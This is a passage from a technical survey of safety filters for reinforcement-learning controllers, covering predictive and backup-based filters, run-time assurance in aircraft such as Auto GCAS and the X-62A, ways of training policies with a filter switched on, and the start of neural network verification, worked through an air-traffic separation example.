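The objective contains only the first action of the sequence. The later actions show that a safe continuation exists. If the policy's action has such a continuation, the filter applies that action unchanged. Otherwise, it applies the closest action that has one. In both cases, it keeps the rest of the sequence as a backup plan.

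The table shows what happens if the policy proposes to hold speed for one more minute and the follower then brakes fully.

| Minute | Action during the previous minute | Closing speed (knots) | Gap if it starts at 7.5 NM | Gap if it starts at 7.2 NM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | | 60 | 7.50 | 7.20 |
| 1 | hold | 60 | 6.50 | 6.20 |
| 2 | slow | 40 | 5.67 | 5.37 |
| 3 | slow | 20 | 5.17 | 4.87 |
| 4 | slow | 0 | 5.00 | 4.70 |

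From 7.5 NM, the plan ends in the terminal set, so the filter accepts the policy's action. From 7.2 NM, it rejects the action, because even full braking after the first minute ends in a loss of separation. The smallest sufficient change is to slow by about 5.4 knots during the first minute, after which full braking is just enough to maintain the 5 NM separation.

The horizon must be long enough for the system to reach the terminal set, or the filter will be overcautious. With a horizon of three minutes, the follower could not hold its speed for a minute and then lose all 60 knots in the remaining two, so the filter would block it from holding speed even at a gap of 50 NM. A short horizon had the opposite effect in the reachability calculation, which has no terminal set. There, it led the program to accept states from which a violation was unavoidable.

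### Why the filter always has a plan

The safety guarantee is proved by induction. Assume the filter finds a valid plan at the start. Suppose that at some later step it has a plan of N actions that leads safely to the terminal set, and it applies the first action. If the model is right, the system moves to the next state in the plan, and the remaining N − 1 actions still lead safely to the terminal set. If the filter can't find a new plan of full length, it follows the rest of the old one. If it still hasn't found a new plan when the old one runs out, the system is in the terminal set, and the known controller takes over. The filter therefore has a safe action at every step, whatever the policy proposes.

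In the encounter, the plan accepted at a gap of 7.5 NM is to hold speed for one minute and then slow for three. A minute later, the gap is 6.5 NM and the policy again proposes to hold speed. No plan that starts this way is valid now, but the three minutes of slowing left from the old plan are still valid.

If the model is slightly wrong, the old plan may no longer work. Wabersich and Zeilinger therefore tighten the constraints by an amount that grows with each step. Suppose the predicted gap can be wrong by up to 0.1 NM per minute. The filter then requires a planned gap of at least 5.1 NM after one minute, 5.2 NM after two and 5.4 NM after four. After the worst possible error in the first minute, the remaining three-minute plan still has a predicted final gap of 5.3 NM, which is exactly what the filter requires. The induction is valid again, but the policy may now hold its speed only when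 the gap is at least 7.9 NM, instead of 7.5 NM.

Adding up the errors like this is too pessimistic if the controller can correct some of them along the way. Wabersich and Zeilinger tighten the limits after i steps by the fraction

ε_i = ε (1 − ρ^{i/2}) / (1 − ρ^{1/2})

where ε is the tightening after one step, and ρ, between 0 and 1, is smaller the faster a controller can correct errors. With ε = 0.02 and ρ = 0.5, the limits never tighten by more than 7 per cent. With ρ = 0.99, the value in the paper's experiment, they tighten by 38 per cent over 20 steps.

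In the experiment, a simulated pendulum had to swing from hanging to upright without going more than 5 degrees past the top. Every plan had to be able to bring it back to near the bottom within 20 steps. The policy learned the task in eight episodes, about 30 seconds of motion, without violating the limits, and the filter intervened less as the model improved. Without the filter, the same policy broke the limits. The guarantee is probabilistic because the error bounds hold only with a stated probability.

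When an error exceeds its bound, the optimisation may have no solution and the reserve plan may fail. In *Predictive control barrier functions*, Wabersich and Zeilinger (2021) added a second optimisation with soft constraints. This optimisation always has a solution and steers the system back towards states where the original filter works, though it cannot undo a violation that has already happened.

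### Filters built around one fallback manoeuvre

Searching all sequences of actions often takes a lot of computation. A filter can reduce this by simulating only a single fallback controller, such as one that always brakes fully. *Backup-Based Safety Filters* (Kim, Menon and colleagues, 2026) compared three ways of doing this.

A backup barrier function is the smallest safety margin along a simulated run of the fallback controller from the present state. In the encounter, simulating full braking gives the same value as the earlier formula, gap − 5 − v²/2400, without anyone having to derive it. The usual quadratic program then corrects the policy's action.

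Model predictive shielding (MPS) leaves the policy in control only if the fallback would still work after one more control interval under the policy. Otherwise, the fallback takes over. With one-minute intervals, MPS also allows the follower to hold its speed from 7.5 NM. At 7.2 NM, however, it switches to full braking, because it can only choose between the two controllers and cannot make a gentle correction of 5.4 knots.

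The third method, called gatekeeper, searches for the longest time the policy can stay in control before switching safely to the fallback. This helps when the fallback is unavailable for a while. Suppose the follower is 12 NM behind the leader and its fallback is to descend to the level below. Traffic on that level will block the descent between one and three minutes from now. MPS finds that the descent would be blocked a minute from now, so it makes the aircraft descend at once. Gatekeeper finds that the aircraft can safely hold its speed for four minutes and then descend, so it leaves the policy in control.

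Kim and colleagues proved that gatekeeper accepts the policy's action in every state where MPS does. They also proved that it accepts the action wherever backup barrier functions leave it unchanged, except possibly at the edge of that region. They then simulated two tasks. In the first, a robot had to pass through a corridor while an obstacle as wide as the corridor repeatedly swept through it, and the fallback was to move into a side pocket. In the second, a vehicle drove on a five-lane road, and the fallback was to change lanes.

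| Task | Method | Time under the original controller | Reached goal | Average computing time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corridor | Backup barrier function | 28.8% | no | 10.3 ms |
| Corridor | MPS | 55.3% | no | 1.3 ms |
| Corridor | gatekeeper | 87.5% | yes | 10.9 ms |
| Road | Backup barrier function | 60.8% | yes | 27.9 ms |
| Road | MPS | 67.5% | yes | 2.6 ms |
| Road | gatekeeper | 100% | yes | 3.6 ms |

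When gatekeeper simulated the possible switching times in parallel, its computing time in the corridor fell to 1.3 milliseconds. Its advantage over the other methods is large, but each figure averages only five runs, the tasks suit a filter that can delay switching, and team member Dimitra Panagou helped invent gatekeeper. Switching later also relies on a longer forecast. For example, if the traffic below slows down, the descent may still be blocked after four minutes.

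All three methods depend on the quality of the fallback. If the follower's fallback slows by only 10 knots per minute, braking uses up 3 NM, and MPS lets the policy hold its speed only at 9 NM or more. Hsu and colleagues suggest training a neural network as the fallback, since it may be far more capable than a simple rule. The filter can use an untrusted network because it simulates what the network would do, under the worst disturbances if necessary, before relying on it.

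The terminal set can also depend on the information the system has gathered. In an example from Hsu and colleagues, a robot explores a building without a map. It takes only actions that leave it able to brake to a stop within the space its sensors have already found to be free. As long as nothing else in the building moves and the sensors never register an obstacle as free space, the robot cannot hit anything.

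### Run-time assurance and handing control back

Switching to a trusted controller is older than these algorithms. In the 1990s, engineers proposed the Simplex architecture, which lets a complex, unproven controller run as long as a simple, proven one can still take over. Aviation engineers usually call this run-time assurance. It has a state monitor, a switch, and a fallback controller. Only these three parts need certification to the highest standard, because the system is designed to stay safe whatever the main controller does.

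A designer also has to decide when the policy gets control back. Suppose MPS makes the follower brake at 7.2 NM and returns control as soon as holding speed passes the check again. After one minute of braking, the gap is 6.37 NM and the closing speed is 40 knots. Holding speed for another minute and then braking would end at 5.03 NM, so the policy regains control and holds speed. A minute later, the fallback has to take over again, which produces control chatter, as with the reachability filter.

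The usual remedy is hysteresis, a stricter condition for returning control to the policy than for letting it keep control. If the check must pass with 0.5 NM to spare, the fallback brakes for three minutes and returns control at a gap of 5.7 NM, with the two aircraft at the same speed. A larger margin means fewer switches but keeps the fallback in control for longer. With a margin of 1 NM, the policy would regain control only if the leader pulled ahead.

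Kouskoulas, Genin and colleagues (2021), in *Verification of Safety in Artificial Intelligence and Reinforcement Learning Systems*, describe a fallback controller for collision avoidance that they had formally proved safe. They applied the same approach to a watchdog that keeps experimental aircraft inside a test range. But they found that the main controller and the fallback can interfere with each other and keep the vehicle from making progress. This led them to study proofs about the neural network itself.

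### Learning when to switch

In *Runtime Safety Assurance Using Reinforcement Learning*, Lazarus, Lopez and Kochenderfer (2020) trained the switch instead of the main controller. A simulated six-rotor drone had to follow a route inside a box-shaped zone, and random winds blew it out of the zone in about a quarter of flights. The fallback was to stop the rotors and open a parachute. At each step, the learned policy chose between "continue" and "deploy", with a penalty of 1 for leaving the zone and a smaller penalty α for deploying.

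The simulator had more than 250 variables, but the switch used only nine: the distance to the edge in three directions, the drone's speed in three directions, the wind speed in the two horizontal directions, and whether the parachute was already open. It estimated the value of each choice as a weighted sum of these variables. Lazarus and colleagues avoided a deep network because a switch that nobody can verify would defeat the purpose of the architecture.

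Random exploration made training difficult because deploying the parachute ends the flight. An algorithm that deploys it with a probability of 1 per cent per step completes only about one in 150 flights of 500 steps, so it has few successful flights to learn from. Lazarus and colleagues solved this by first training on flights controlled by a simple rule, which deployed the parachute at a fixed distance from the edge.

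Over a range of penalties, the learned switch kept the drone in the zone more often than the fixed-distance rule did for the same rate of parachute use. That rule is a weak baseline, though, because it ignores speed. There is also no proof that the learned switch will deploy the parachute in time, and its penalties trade safety against performance, as in ordinary RL. Lazarus and colleagues left returning control after a switch for future work, since a drone can't resume its flight after opening a parachute.

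### What has flown

The best-known system of this kind in service, the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), protects human pilots. It uses the aircraft's position and performance and a digital terrain map to predict whether the aircraft is about to hit the ground. If so, according to Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS*, it rolls the wings level and pulls up at 5 g at the last instant, unless the pilot overrides it. In one case, a student pilot in Arizona lost consciousness in a hard turn, and the system began to pull his F-16 out of a dive as he came to.

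Lockheed Martin credits Auto GCAS with saving 13 pilots and 12 F-16s since late 2014, though the count is undated and may now be higher. More than 600 F-16s carried the system when the company was preparing for its 2019 installation on the F-35. Flying an undamaged aircraft into the ground causes 75 per cent of F-16 pilot deaths, and the Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* estimates that the system can prevent 98 per cent of these crashes. Weber's *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS* (2024) describes a related system for avoiding collisions between aircraft and another that combines the two.

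These saves are stronger evidence than any simulation that automatic switching works on a fast aircraft. But Auto GCAS only protects against hitting the ground, which doesn't move and is well mapped, while a system for avoiding air traffic has to predict how other aircraft will move.

Learned controllers have flown on the X-62A, a modified two-seat F-16. DARPA (2023), the US defence research agency, reports that four organisations tested different AI agents on the aircraft in December 2022 with a safety pilot aboard. The agents later flew mock dogfights against a piloted F-16, coming within 2,000 feet of it at 1,200 miles per hour. Edwards Air Force Base reports that the programme changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software over 21 test flights.

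The X-62A's monitor, a set of "safety trips" that check more than 200 limits, dates from the late 1990s and was not changed for the AI flights, according to The Air Current. The safety pilots could also disconnect the AI, but never had to during the dogfights, according to the Air Force Research Laboratory's *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning*. Even if all 21 flights had used identical software and no pilot had needed to step in, the rule of three would show only that a pilot probably has to step in on fewer than one flight in seven.

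In *X-62 VISTA Conducts AI-Controlled Intercepts with IRST Pod*, D'Urso (2026) reports that in further tests the X-62 made 27 autonomous intercepts over eight flights, using data from an infrared sensor. In July, DARPA (2026) announced that an AI agent was flying, under human supervision, an F-16 converted from the ordinary fleet. These flights show that a learned agent can control a fighter within a monitored envelope. They provide little evidence about how well an automatic fallback would perform, because a trained pilot was available as the fallback.

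### Recent tests of filters based on MPC

Roullier, Chevet and colleagues (2026), in *A Safe and Efficient Control Strategy for a Weakly Instrumented Wheeled Loader*, tested a predictive safety filter on a 23.2-tonne construction vehicle. The loader is hard to model because its sensors do not even show which gear it is in. One RL policy therefore operates the engine, gears and brakes to follow speed commands, which makes the loader's response simple enough to predict with a few equations. A second RL policy proposes speeds and steering angles, and the filter checks them about four times a second.

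Every plan must end in a state from which the loader can stop before reaching an obstacle. At a steady 2 metres per second, the paper's formula gives a stopping distance of 3.3 metres, and the filter adds room for the two halves of the vehicle to swing as the steering settles. The safety proof is the induction described above, with a stop command at the end of each plan. It holds as long as the prediction error stays within a margin. Roullier and colleagues set this margin to the largest error in their recorded data, which a later run could exceed.

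In simulation, a filter that minimised only the change to the next command had the same trouble as the drone at the wall. It stalled in front of the first obstacle, switching rapidly between commands, and never got past it. A filter that stayed close to the policy's commands over the whole horizon got round every obstacle in 177 seconds, but strayed an average of 3.6 metres from its moving target on the planned route. Roullier and colleagues' version, which also penalised deviations from the path the policy intended, took 137 seconds, with an average error of 1.5 metres.

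They then tested this version on the real loader, using a route deliberately placed 0.75 metres from a wall. The loader is 3 metres wide, so it would have hit the wall if its centre had followed the route. The filter kept the loader's side about half a metre from the wall and then brought the loader back to the route. This is good evidence that the method works outside the laboratory, though it comes from a single production cycle with fixed obstacles.

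Staying close to the policy's proposal is harder when the policy proposes several manoeuvres, such as passing an obstacle on the left or the right. *Predictive Safety Filter for Multi-Modal Learned Policies* (2026) compares filters for this case with horizons of one and two seconds. In one simulated run, the unfiltered policy chose the right-hand side and crashed. A filter can check each manoeuvre separately and pick the best safe one, but it then has to solve one optimisation per manoeuvre at every step. The paper proposes a single optimisation that accounts for all the manoeuvres.

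A filter that relies only on a short simulation offers less protection. *Energy-Aware Path Following* (2026) added such a filter to an RL policy for steering an electric car. The filter simulated several steering commands and chose the acceptable one closest to the policy's. In normal driving, the filter made almost no difference. When the car started up to 4.2 metres off its path, the filter intervened often but did not prevent every departure from the permitted corridor, and the paper explicitly does not claim that it is a safety certificate.

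MPC can also replace the policy instead of filtering it. Kaypak, Krishnamurthy and Khorrami (2026), in *A Control Barrier Function-Constrained Model Predictive Control Framework for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, learn a dynamics model and a barrier function h from experience, then search for the action sequence with the highest reward that satisfies the barrier condition on average. They derive an upper bound on the probability of leaving the safe set within a given number of steps. Suppose h starts at almost 1, may fall by an average of 1 per cent per step, and varies randomly with a standard deviation of 0.01. Over 100 steps, an earlier bound that uses only the range of h is 54 per cent. The new bound uses the fact that large deviations are rare, and is below 0.1 per cent if the noise is Gaussian. The method outperformed its competitors in simulation. The bound applies to the real system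 only if the learned barrier function is correct and satisfies the barrier condition on that system.

### Computing time and late intervention

A look-ahead filter has to finish its calculation before the next action is due. On the loader, a new command was due every 0.25 seconds but arrived after 0.28 seconds on average, with one delay of 0.59 seconds as the vehicle slowly approached its final stop. At 2 metres per second, the loader would travel 1.2 metres in that time. A filter that runs out of time can take the next action from the reserve plan. It can do the same if the optimisation program misses a valid plan, which can happen with complicated constraints. The system then behaves more cautiously than necessary but stays safe.

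Air traffic control leaves more time, since instructions are seconds or minutes apart, but the search is much larger. With 72 headings and 20 levels, there are 1,440 combinations for one aircraft, about 2 million for two and 4 × 10³¹ for ten, before considering when to give each instruction. Simulating one fallback manoeuvre for all ten aircraft is much easier than finding one that keeps them all apart.

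A filter that intervenes as late as possible also leaves no margin for delay. The plan accepted at 7.5 NM ends with a gap of exactly 5 NM. If the instruction to slow reaches the crew 30 seconds late, the aircraft ends up 4.5 NM behind the leader. The designer has to include such delays in the model, which makes the filter intervene earlier.

Auto GCAS is required to intervene late. One of the design rules Air Combat Command lists for it is that the system should activate only when a ground collision is otherwise certain, so that it does not interfere with pilots who fly low on purpose. This leaves a small margin, since a jet diving at 30 degrees and 250 metres per second loses roughly 210 metres of height in a 5 g pull-up, and another 125 metres for every second before the pull begins.

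When there is no benefit in waiting, a filter that corrects early can correct more gently. *Boundary Sampling to Learn Predictive Safety Filters via Pontryagin's Maximum Principle* (2026) tested a learned filter on a real car whose driver tried to race around an oval track. The filter slowed the car before the bend so that it could get round, but still had to add up to 0.6 radians (34 degrees) to the driver's steering command near the edge of the track. An airliner's crew and passengers would tolerate only much gentler corrections, which favours a filter that looks several minutes ahead and spreads the correction over that time.

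## Training a policy with its safeguard switched on

Engineers can add a safety filter after training a policy, or switch it on from the first training step. With the filter on, the policy can explore without failing, which is essential if it learns on real equipment. But the filter also changes the training data, which then include the results of actions the policy did not choose, but not the results of the unsafe actions the filter blocked. If engineers handle this badly, the policy may fail to learn its task or learn to rely on the filter.

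### Masking, replacement and projection

*Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues, 2022) surveys 47 papers on RL with absolute safety guarantees during both training and operation. It sorts the methods by how they handle unsafe actions.

Action masking hides forbidden actions from the policy, as a pre-shield does. If the policy chooses from a list, the program sets the probability of each forbidden action to zero and scales up the others:

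π_m(a | s) = π(a | s) / Σ π(b | s), summed over the allowed actions b

In the encounter where the follower is 7.2 NM behind the leader and closing at 60 knots, the follower must lose at least 5.4 knots in the next minute. If the policy gives a 70 per cent probability to holding speed, 20 per cent to slowing by 10 knots and 10 per cent to slowing by 20 knots, masking "hold" raises the last two probabilities to 67 and 33 per cent.

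Q-learning estimates the long-run reward of an action as the immediate reward plus the value of the best action in the next state. It must also apply the mask when selecting that best action. Otherwise, the estimate could depend on the network's value for "hold" at 7.2 NM, which is only a guess because the algorithm has never tried that action there.

Masking is harder when actions can take any value in a range. Krasowski and colleagues rescale the policy's full range of outputs to fit the safe range, but both ranges must have the same centre. At 7.2 NM, the follower can slow by 0 to 20 knots in the next minute, and anything from 5.4 to 20 is safe. The largest safe range centred on 10 runs from 5.4 to 14.6, so the policy could not slow by more than 14.6 knots. At 6.5 NM, only full braking is safe, so no safe range is centred on 10.

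Action replacement checks the policy's proposed action and, if it is unsafe, substitutes a safe one that is either chosen by a fallback controller or sampled at random. Action projection substitutes the safe action nearest to the proposed one, as barrier filters and predictive safety filters do. If the policy proposes to hold speed at 7.2 NM, replacement might slow the aircraft by the full 20 knots, while projection slows it by 5.4 knots.

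Projection makes the policy explore the edge of the safe set far more than the interior, because it changes every proposed speed below 5.4 knots to exactly 5.4. Krasowski and colleagues found that actions at the edge often left few safe actions at the next step. Random replacement samples evenly from all the safe actions.

### Which action the algorithm should store

RL algorithms learn from records of a state, an action, a reward and the next state. With masking, the system carries out the action the policy chose. With replacement and projection, it may carry out a different action, so the engineer has to decide which of the two to store. The table shows the four options for a case where the policy proposes "hold" at 7.2 NM but the filter slows the aircraft by 5.4 knots.

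| Option | Stored action | Stored reward |
|---|---|---|
| Proposed action | hold | reward for slowing by 5.4 knots |
| Proposed action with penalty | hold | the same reward minus a penalty |
| Executed action | slow by 5.4 knots | reward for slowing by 5.4 knots |
| Both | one record of each of the two previous kinds | as above |

The reward always comes from the executed action. Suppose the designer means to subtract a point for each instruction to a pilot, but the program counts only the policy's own instructions. The filter's instructions then carry no penalty, so the policy learns to leave every conflict to the filter.

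A record of the proposed action is accurate as long as the filter stays on, since proposing "hold" at 7.2 NM does lead to gentle slowing. But the filter changes unsafe proposals to slow by 0, 2 or 5 knots to the same 5.4, so they all earn the same reward and the algorithm cannot learn that 5 is nearly right. Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues (2025) call this action aliasing in *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection*.

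A penalty proportional to the correction restores the difference, because the three corrections are 5.4, 3.4 and 0.4 knots. In earlier experiments that Markgraf and colleagues cite, including some with a real drone, such penalties often worked better than constant ones or none. They also avoid the trade-off that comes with penalising failures, because the filter already ensures safety and the policy can escape the penalty, without losing anything, by proposing the safe action itself. Only a policy that chooses partly at random will still incur some penalty near the edge of the safe set, and it may therefore stay away from the edge.

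*Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* recommends assigning the reward to the action the shield chose. A record of that action and its reward is accurate whether or not the shield is on, but it causes problems for on-policy algorithms such as PPO, which assume that the stored actions came from the current policy. Suppose the policy proposes "hold" 90 per cent of the time and "slow" 10 per cent, and the shield changes every "hold" to "slow". The records then contain only "slow". If some runs go worse than expected for an unrelated reason, PPO makes "slow" less likely and "hold" more likely, although both proposals led to the same action. If PPO had stored the proposals instead, its adjustments would have cancelled out on average.

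Off-policy algorithms can learn from actions that another controller chose, so storing the executed action suits them better. A common example is soft actor-critic (SAC), which trains a policy together with a second network, the critic, which estimates the long-run reward of each action.

Gros, Zanon and Bemporad (2020) analysed the problem mathematically in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Projection on a Safe Set*. They concluded that projection generally disrupts Q-learning, but that a simple alternative solves this. Policy gradient methods, which include PPO, need simple corrections to keep their updates unbiased.

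### Comparative tests

Krasowski and colleagues compared masking, random replacement and projection on two simulated tasks, balancing a pendulum and keeping a drone hovering in a vertical plane. They used four RL algorithms, one of them in two versions, with ten training runs each, and gave every method the same safe set. During training, the algorithms without a safeguard violated the safety limits even after their performance had levelled off, while those using any of the three methods never violated them.

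On the drone task, replacement produced the highest average reward and needed the fewest interventions. Storing the proposed action with a penalty worked best for both replacement and projection, and exceeded the unfiltered average. Storing the executed action helped projection but hurt replacement, especially with PPO. This fits the explanation above, since a replacement action is usually further than a projected one from anything the policy would have chosen.

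Krasowski and colleagues advise against projection unless the engineer already has a barrier function or a predictive filter, partly because small rounding errors can leave the optimisation without a solution. Their ranking may not apply to air traffic, however, because their pendulum has only two state variables and their drone six, and because a random safe instruction would make little sense to a crew.

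Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues (2022), in *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance*, trained 880 policies on a pendulum and two spacecraft docking tasks and tested each with the filter on and off. The table shows their results for PPO on the two-dimensional docking task, where the speed limit falls as the spacecraft approaches its target. The filter switched to a fallback controller at the edge of a precomputed safe set. Each figure averages ten training runs with 100 tests each.

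| Training method | Docked, filter on | Docked, filter off | Steps over the speed limits per test, filter off |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter, no penalty | 60% | 47% | 132 |
| No filter, penalty for violations | 67% | 68% | 1.1 |
| Filter, proposed action stored | 85% | 83% | 155 |
| Filter, proposed action with penalty | 88% | 89% | 1.2 |
| Filter, executed action stored | 0% | 0% | 18 |

Without its filter, the policy in the third row docked successfully in 83 per cent of tests but broke the speed limits in two thirds of all steps. Adding a small penalty for each intervention during training almost eliminated these violations. Training with a penalty but no filter also almost eliminated them, and Hamilton and colleagues conclude that a good reward function generally matters more than safe exploration. With SAC, no method docked in more than 6 per cent of tests on this task, perhaps because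 the rewards had been designed for PPO.

*Learning When to Act* (2026) tested policies that choose both a control action and how long to wait before the next one. With the filter and its penalty, the average wait was 1.27 to 1.84 times as long as without them, depending on the task. For a cart balancing a pole, the average wait was 0.308 seconds with them and 0.167 without. The experiment removed the filter and the penalty together, so it does not show which of them lengthened the wait.

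When Hamilton and colleagues tried to replicate earlier studies, they also found that some had given the new safe method easier starting states or better-tuned settings than its competitors. Almost all the claimed improvements disappeared once they corrected for this, which is a reason to distrust many comparisons in this field.

### Why a permissive filter need not reduce performance

Oh and colleagues proved in 2025 that a sufficiently permissive filter does not limit how good a policy can become, even though it blocks some actions. They published the proof in conference proceedings in July 2026.

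The analysis compares two versions of the same problem. In the safety-critical MDP, the policy may use only safe actions, meaning those that are certain to keep the system in the largest safe set. In the filtered MDP, the filter is effectively part of the environment. The policy may propose any action a, and the filter turns it into φ(s, a), which determines both the reward and the next state.

In the theorem, a filter is "sufficiently permissive" if it always returns a safe action and leaves every safe proposed action unchanged. It may replace an unsafe proposed action with any safe one.

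Let V(s) be the highest expected reward that any policy can achieve from state s in the filtered MDP. It satisfies

V(s) = max over all actions a of { r(s, φ(s, a)) + γ E[V(s′)] }

where s′ is the state that follows φ(s, a). As a runs through all possible actions, φ(s, a) runs through exactly the safe ones, because the filter never returns an unsafe action and returns each safe action when the policy proposes it. The equation is therefore equivalent to

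V(s) = max over safe actions b of { r(s, b) + γ E[V(s′)] }

This is the equation for the best safe policy in the original problem. If rewards are bounded and γ is below 1, it has only one bounded solution, so the best filtered policy and the best safe policy earn the same expected reward. A policy that comes within some amount of the best filtered policy's expected reward therefore comes within the same amount of the best safe policy's.

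If the filter stays the same during training, the filtered MDP is still an ordinary MDP, so proofs that an RL algorithm eventually finds the best policy still apply. But these proofs mostly cover simple cases, such as tabular Q-learning, and a deep network may settle on a poor policy with or without a filter. The theorem does not cover how long training takes, and it holds only if the same filter stays on after training.

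Oh and colleagues tested the idea in Safety Gymnasium, a standard collection of simulated robot tasks. In one task, described earlier, the car had to reach a goal among pillars, and in the other it had to drive fast around a circle inside four walls. They trained SAC with two filters, both based on a learned fallback policy, and repeated each experiment five times. One filter used a neural network to estimate whether a state was safe. The other simulated the proposed action followed by up to 100 steps of the fallback, and accepted the action only if the car could stop safely.

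Only the simulation-based filter prevented every violation. The network-based filter made some errors but still allowed fewer violations than CPO or unfiltered SAC. Both filtered policies ended with rewards at least as high as the unfiltered ones. On the circle task, where the reward favors driving fast near the walls, the simulation-based filter also made learning much faster and led to the highest reward.

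These results go beyond the theorem in one respect, because neither filter was perfectly permissive. The simulation-based filter rejected any action from which its particular fallback could not stop in time. But Oh and colleagues compared their policies with other trained policies, since nobody knows the reward of the best safe policy, so the experiments could have missed a small loss of performance.

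### Filters that block too much

Real filters block many safe actions as well as unsafe ones, so the maximum in the proof runs over only the safe actions that the filter allows. Training can find the best policy within that set, but not a better one that needs a blocked action. Suppose aircraft fly along a route at 450 knots, 5 NM apart, so that 90 pass each hour. If the filter adds a margin of 1 NM for errors in its model, at most 75 can pass each hour, whatever the policy.

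The theorem therefore shows that safety reduces long-run performance only through the filter's excess caution. Engineers can reduce this loss by improving the filter, without changing the learning algorithm. A cautious filter may also slow learning. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* warns that a restrictive shield can prevent the policy from exploring enough to find the best solution.

The theorem's absolute definition of safety is a more serious limitation for air traffic. If pilots may miss instructions, a perfect filter, like an absolute shield, would have to keep every follower from catching up at all. The theorem would still hold, but the best safe policy would be of little use. Controllers that accept a small risk need a probabilistic filter, which the theorem does not cover.

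### Dependence on the filter

A policy depends on its filter if it behaves safely or completes its task only while the filter is on. Hamilton and colleagues found that training with a filter always carries this risk. In two-dimensional docking tests, they trained PPO policies with a filter that simulated its fallback controller instead of using a precomputed safe set. Policies trained without a penalty docked in 92 per cent of tests with the filter on, but only 34 per cent with it off. With a penalty, the rates were 73 per cent with the filter on and 46 per cent with it off. In three dimensions, the penalty prevented any drop when the filter was turned off. Whether a policy became dependent varied between training runs, even with identical settings.

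The policy's dependence on the filter is harmless as long as the filter works, since the theorem guarantees good performance only for the two together. It becomes dangerous if the filter crashes or cannot keep up, because the policy's unsafe proposals then take effect for the first time, in states the policy has rarely or never seen.

With a penalty, the policy learns about the filter through the reward. Another approach makes the filter the last layer of the policy network, so that the algorithm can calculate how a small change in the network's weights would affect the executed action. For this to work, the filter must be differentiable, meaning that its output has a well-defined slope. Markgraf and colleagues proved that, under mild assumptions, this approach has the same best achievable reward as treating the filter as part of the environment.

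In practice, action aliasing harms differentiable filters more. At 7.2 NM, the filter corrects proposals of both 2 and 3 knots to 5.4 knots, so the slope is zero and the algorithm receives no signal to improve. With several controls, the signal disappears only in the direction the filter corrects. With an added penalty for corrections, differentiable filters matched or outperformed the simpler approach on a range of tasks, though they require more computation.

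In *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields*, Ju, Peters and Arenz (2026) trained a simulated four-legged robot with PPO and a differentiable filter. A group of neural networks predicted whether the robot would avoid failure over a number of future steps, and a simple formula corrected the action when the predicted safety was low. An extra term in the training objective encouraged the policy to need fewer corrections. The robot failed less often when pushed or on rough ground than it did with PPO alone. But because the filter was also learned, it provided no proof of safety.

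### Removing the filter after training

CBF-RL, which Yang and colleagues introduced in 2025, is meant to make the filter unnecessary after training. During training, a barrier filter corrects the policy's actions, and the reward penalises both the filter's interventions and breaches of the barrier condition. *Distilling Safety Filters for Filter-free Multi-agent RL* (Gadipudi, Sojoudi and Tomlin, 2026) tested its own multi-robot version of CBF-RL. Without the filter, a single robot collided in at most 4 per cent of runs, but three robots that, like real vehicles, needed time to change speed had collisions in 23 to 67 per cent. This was a hard test for CBF-RL, which was designed for single robots.

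Gadipudi and colleagues removed the filter because a joint filter for 20 robots has to handle 190 pairs of robots and needs every robot's state and proposed action. It also took 16.9 milliseconds per step, compared with 0.6 milliseconds for each robot to run its own policy.

Their method also keeps the filter on throughout training, and no training run had a collision. To avoid aliasing, it stores the executed actions and learns with implicit Q-learning, an algorithm that never estimates the value of an action missing from the data. But the filter also keeps near-collisions out of the data, so the policy would have no examples of how to respond to one. The program therefore generates such states, for example two robots heading towards each other at close range, and computes the filter's action in each. The policy learns to imitate those actions, a process called distillation.

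The next table shows how often policies collided without a filter. All had trained with three robots and four obstacles. The test with 16 robots had only two obstacles.

| Training method | Runs with a collision, 3 robots | Runs with a collision, 16 robots |
|---|---|---|
| SAC | 98% | 100% |
| Implicit Q-learning | 8% | 100% |
| SAC and distillation | 0% | 13% |
| Implicit Q-learning and distillation | 0% | 7% |
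| Distillation alone | 0% | 2% |

Distillation contributes most of the safety. In the crowded test, a policy trained by distillation alone was safer than one that also learned from rewards, but only 93 per cent of its robots reached their goals, compared with almost all for the other policy.

Policies trained with the full method used only what each robot could sense nearby and had no collisions in 1,800 runs across six settings. With 300 runs in each setting, the rule of three gives an upper bound of about 1 per cent on the collision rate in each. In tests with up to five small real drones, every drone reached its goal without contact in 17 of 18 flights.

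A valid filter keeps the system safe whatever the policy proposes. Removing it gives up that guarantee, because safety then depends on how accurately the policy imitates the filter. For vehicles that can change speed instantly, Gadipudi and colleagues proved that if the policy never violates the barrier condition by more than ν, the barrier function never falls below −ν/α, where α is the decay rate. If α is 0.5 per minute and the policy closes the gap at most 0.1 NM per minute faster than the filter would allow, the gap can fall at most 0.2 NM below the filter's limit, however long the flight lasts. A policy trained with the filter set to 5.2 NM would therefore keep a gap of at least 5 NM.

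But training measures only the average error over sampled states. To turn this average into a collision probability, Gadipudi and colleagues assume that the policy visits no region more than C times as often as the training samples do. The probability that a pair has collided at any given step is then at most

C · E[ν²] / (αρ)²

where ρ is the safety margin and the average E runs over the training samples. If C is 10 and the typical (root mean square) violation is 1 per cent of αρ, the bound is 0.1 per cent per step. Adding this up over 1,000 steps, which is 50 seconds for these robots, gives 100 per cent, so the bound no longer rules anything out. For vehicles that need time to change speed, the proof includes an extra error term that can use up most of the margin, and Gadipudi and colleagues rely on tests instead.

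An absolute guarantee without a filter would require proving that the violation stays below αρ in every state the policy can reach, which means verifying the neural network.

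## Verifying the neural network itself

To prove that a policy's own decisions are safe, engineers use neural network verification tools.

### How a tool proves a property

The engineer gives the tool a network, a region of inputs and a set of forbidden outputs. The tool searches the region for an input that leads to a forbidden output. If it finds one, it returns it as a counterexample. If it can show that none exists, it has proved the property.

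The region contains infinitely many inputs, so the tool cannot try them all and relies on the network's structure instead. Most units in the networks discussed here are rectified linear units (ReLUs), which calculate a weighted sum z and output max(0, z). A ReLU is active if z is positive, in which case it outputs z. Otherwise it is inactive and outputs 0. Both cases are linear, so once the tool has fixed the case for every unit, the whole network is a linear function, and linear programming can decide exactly whether a forbidden output is possible.

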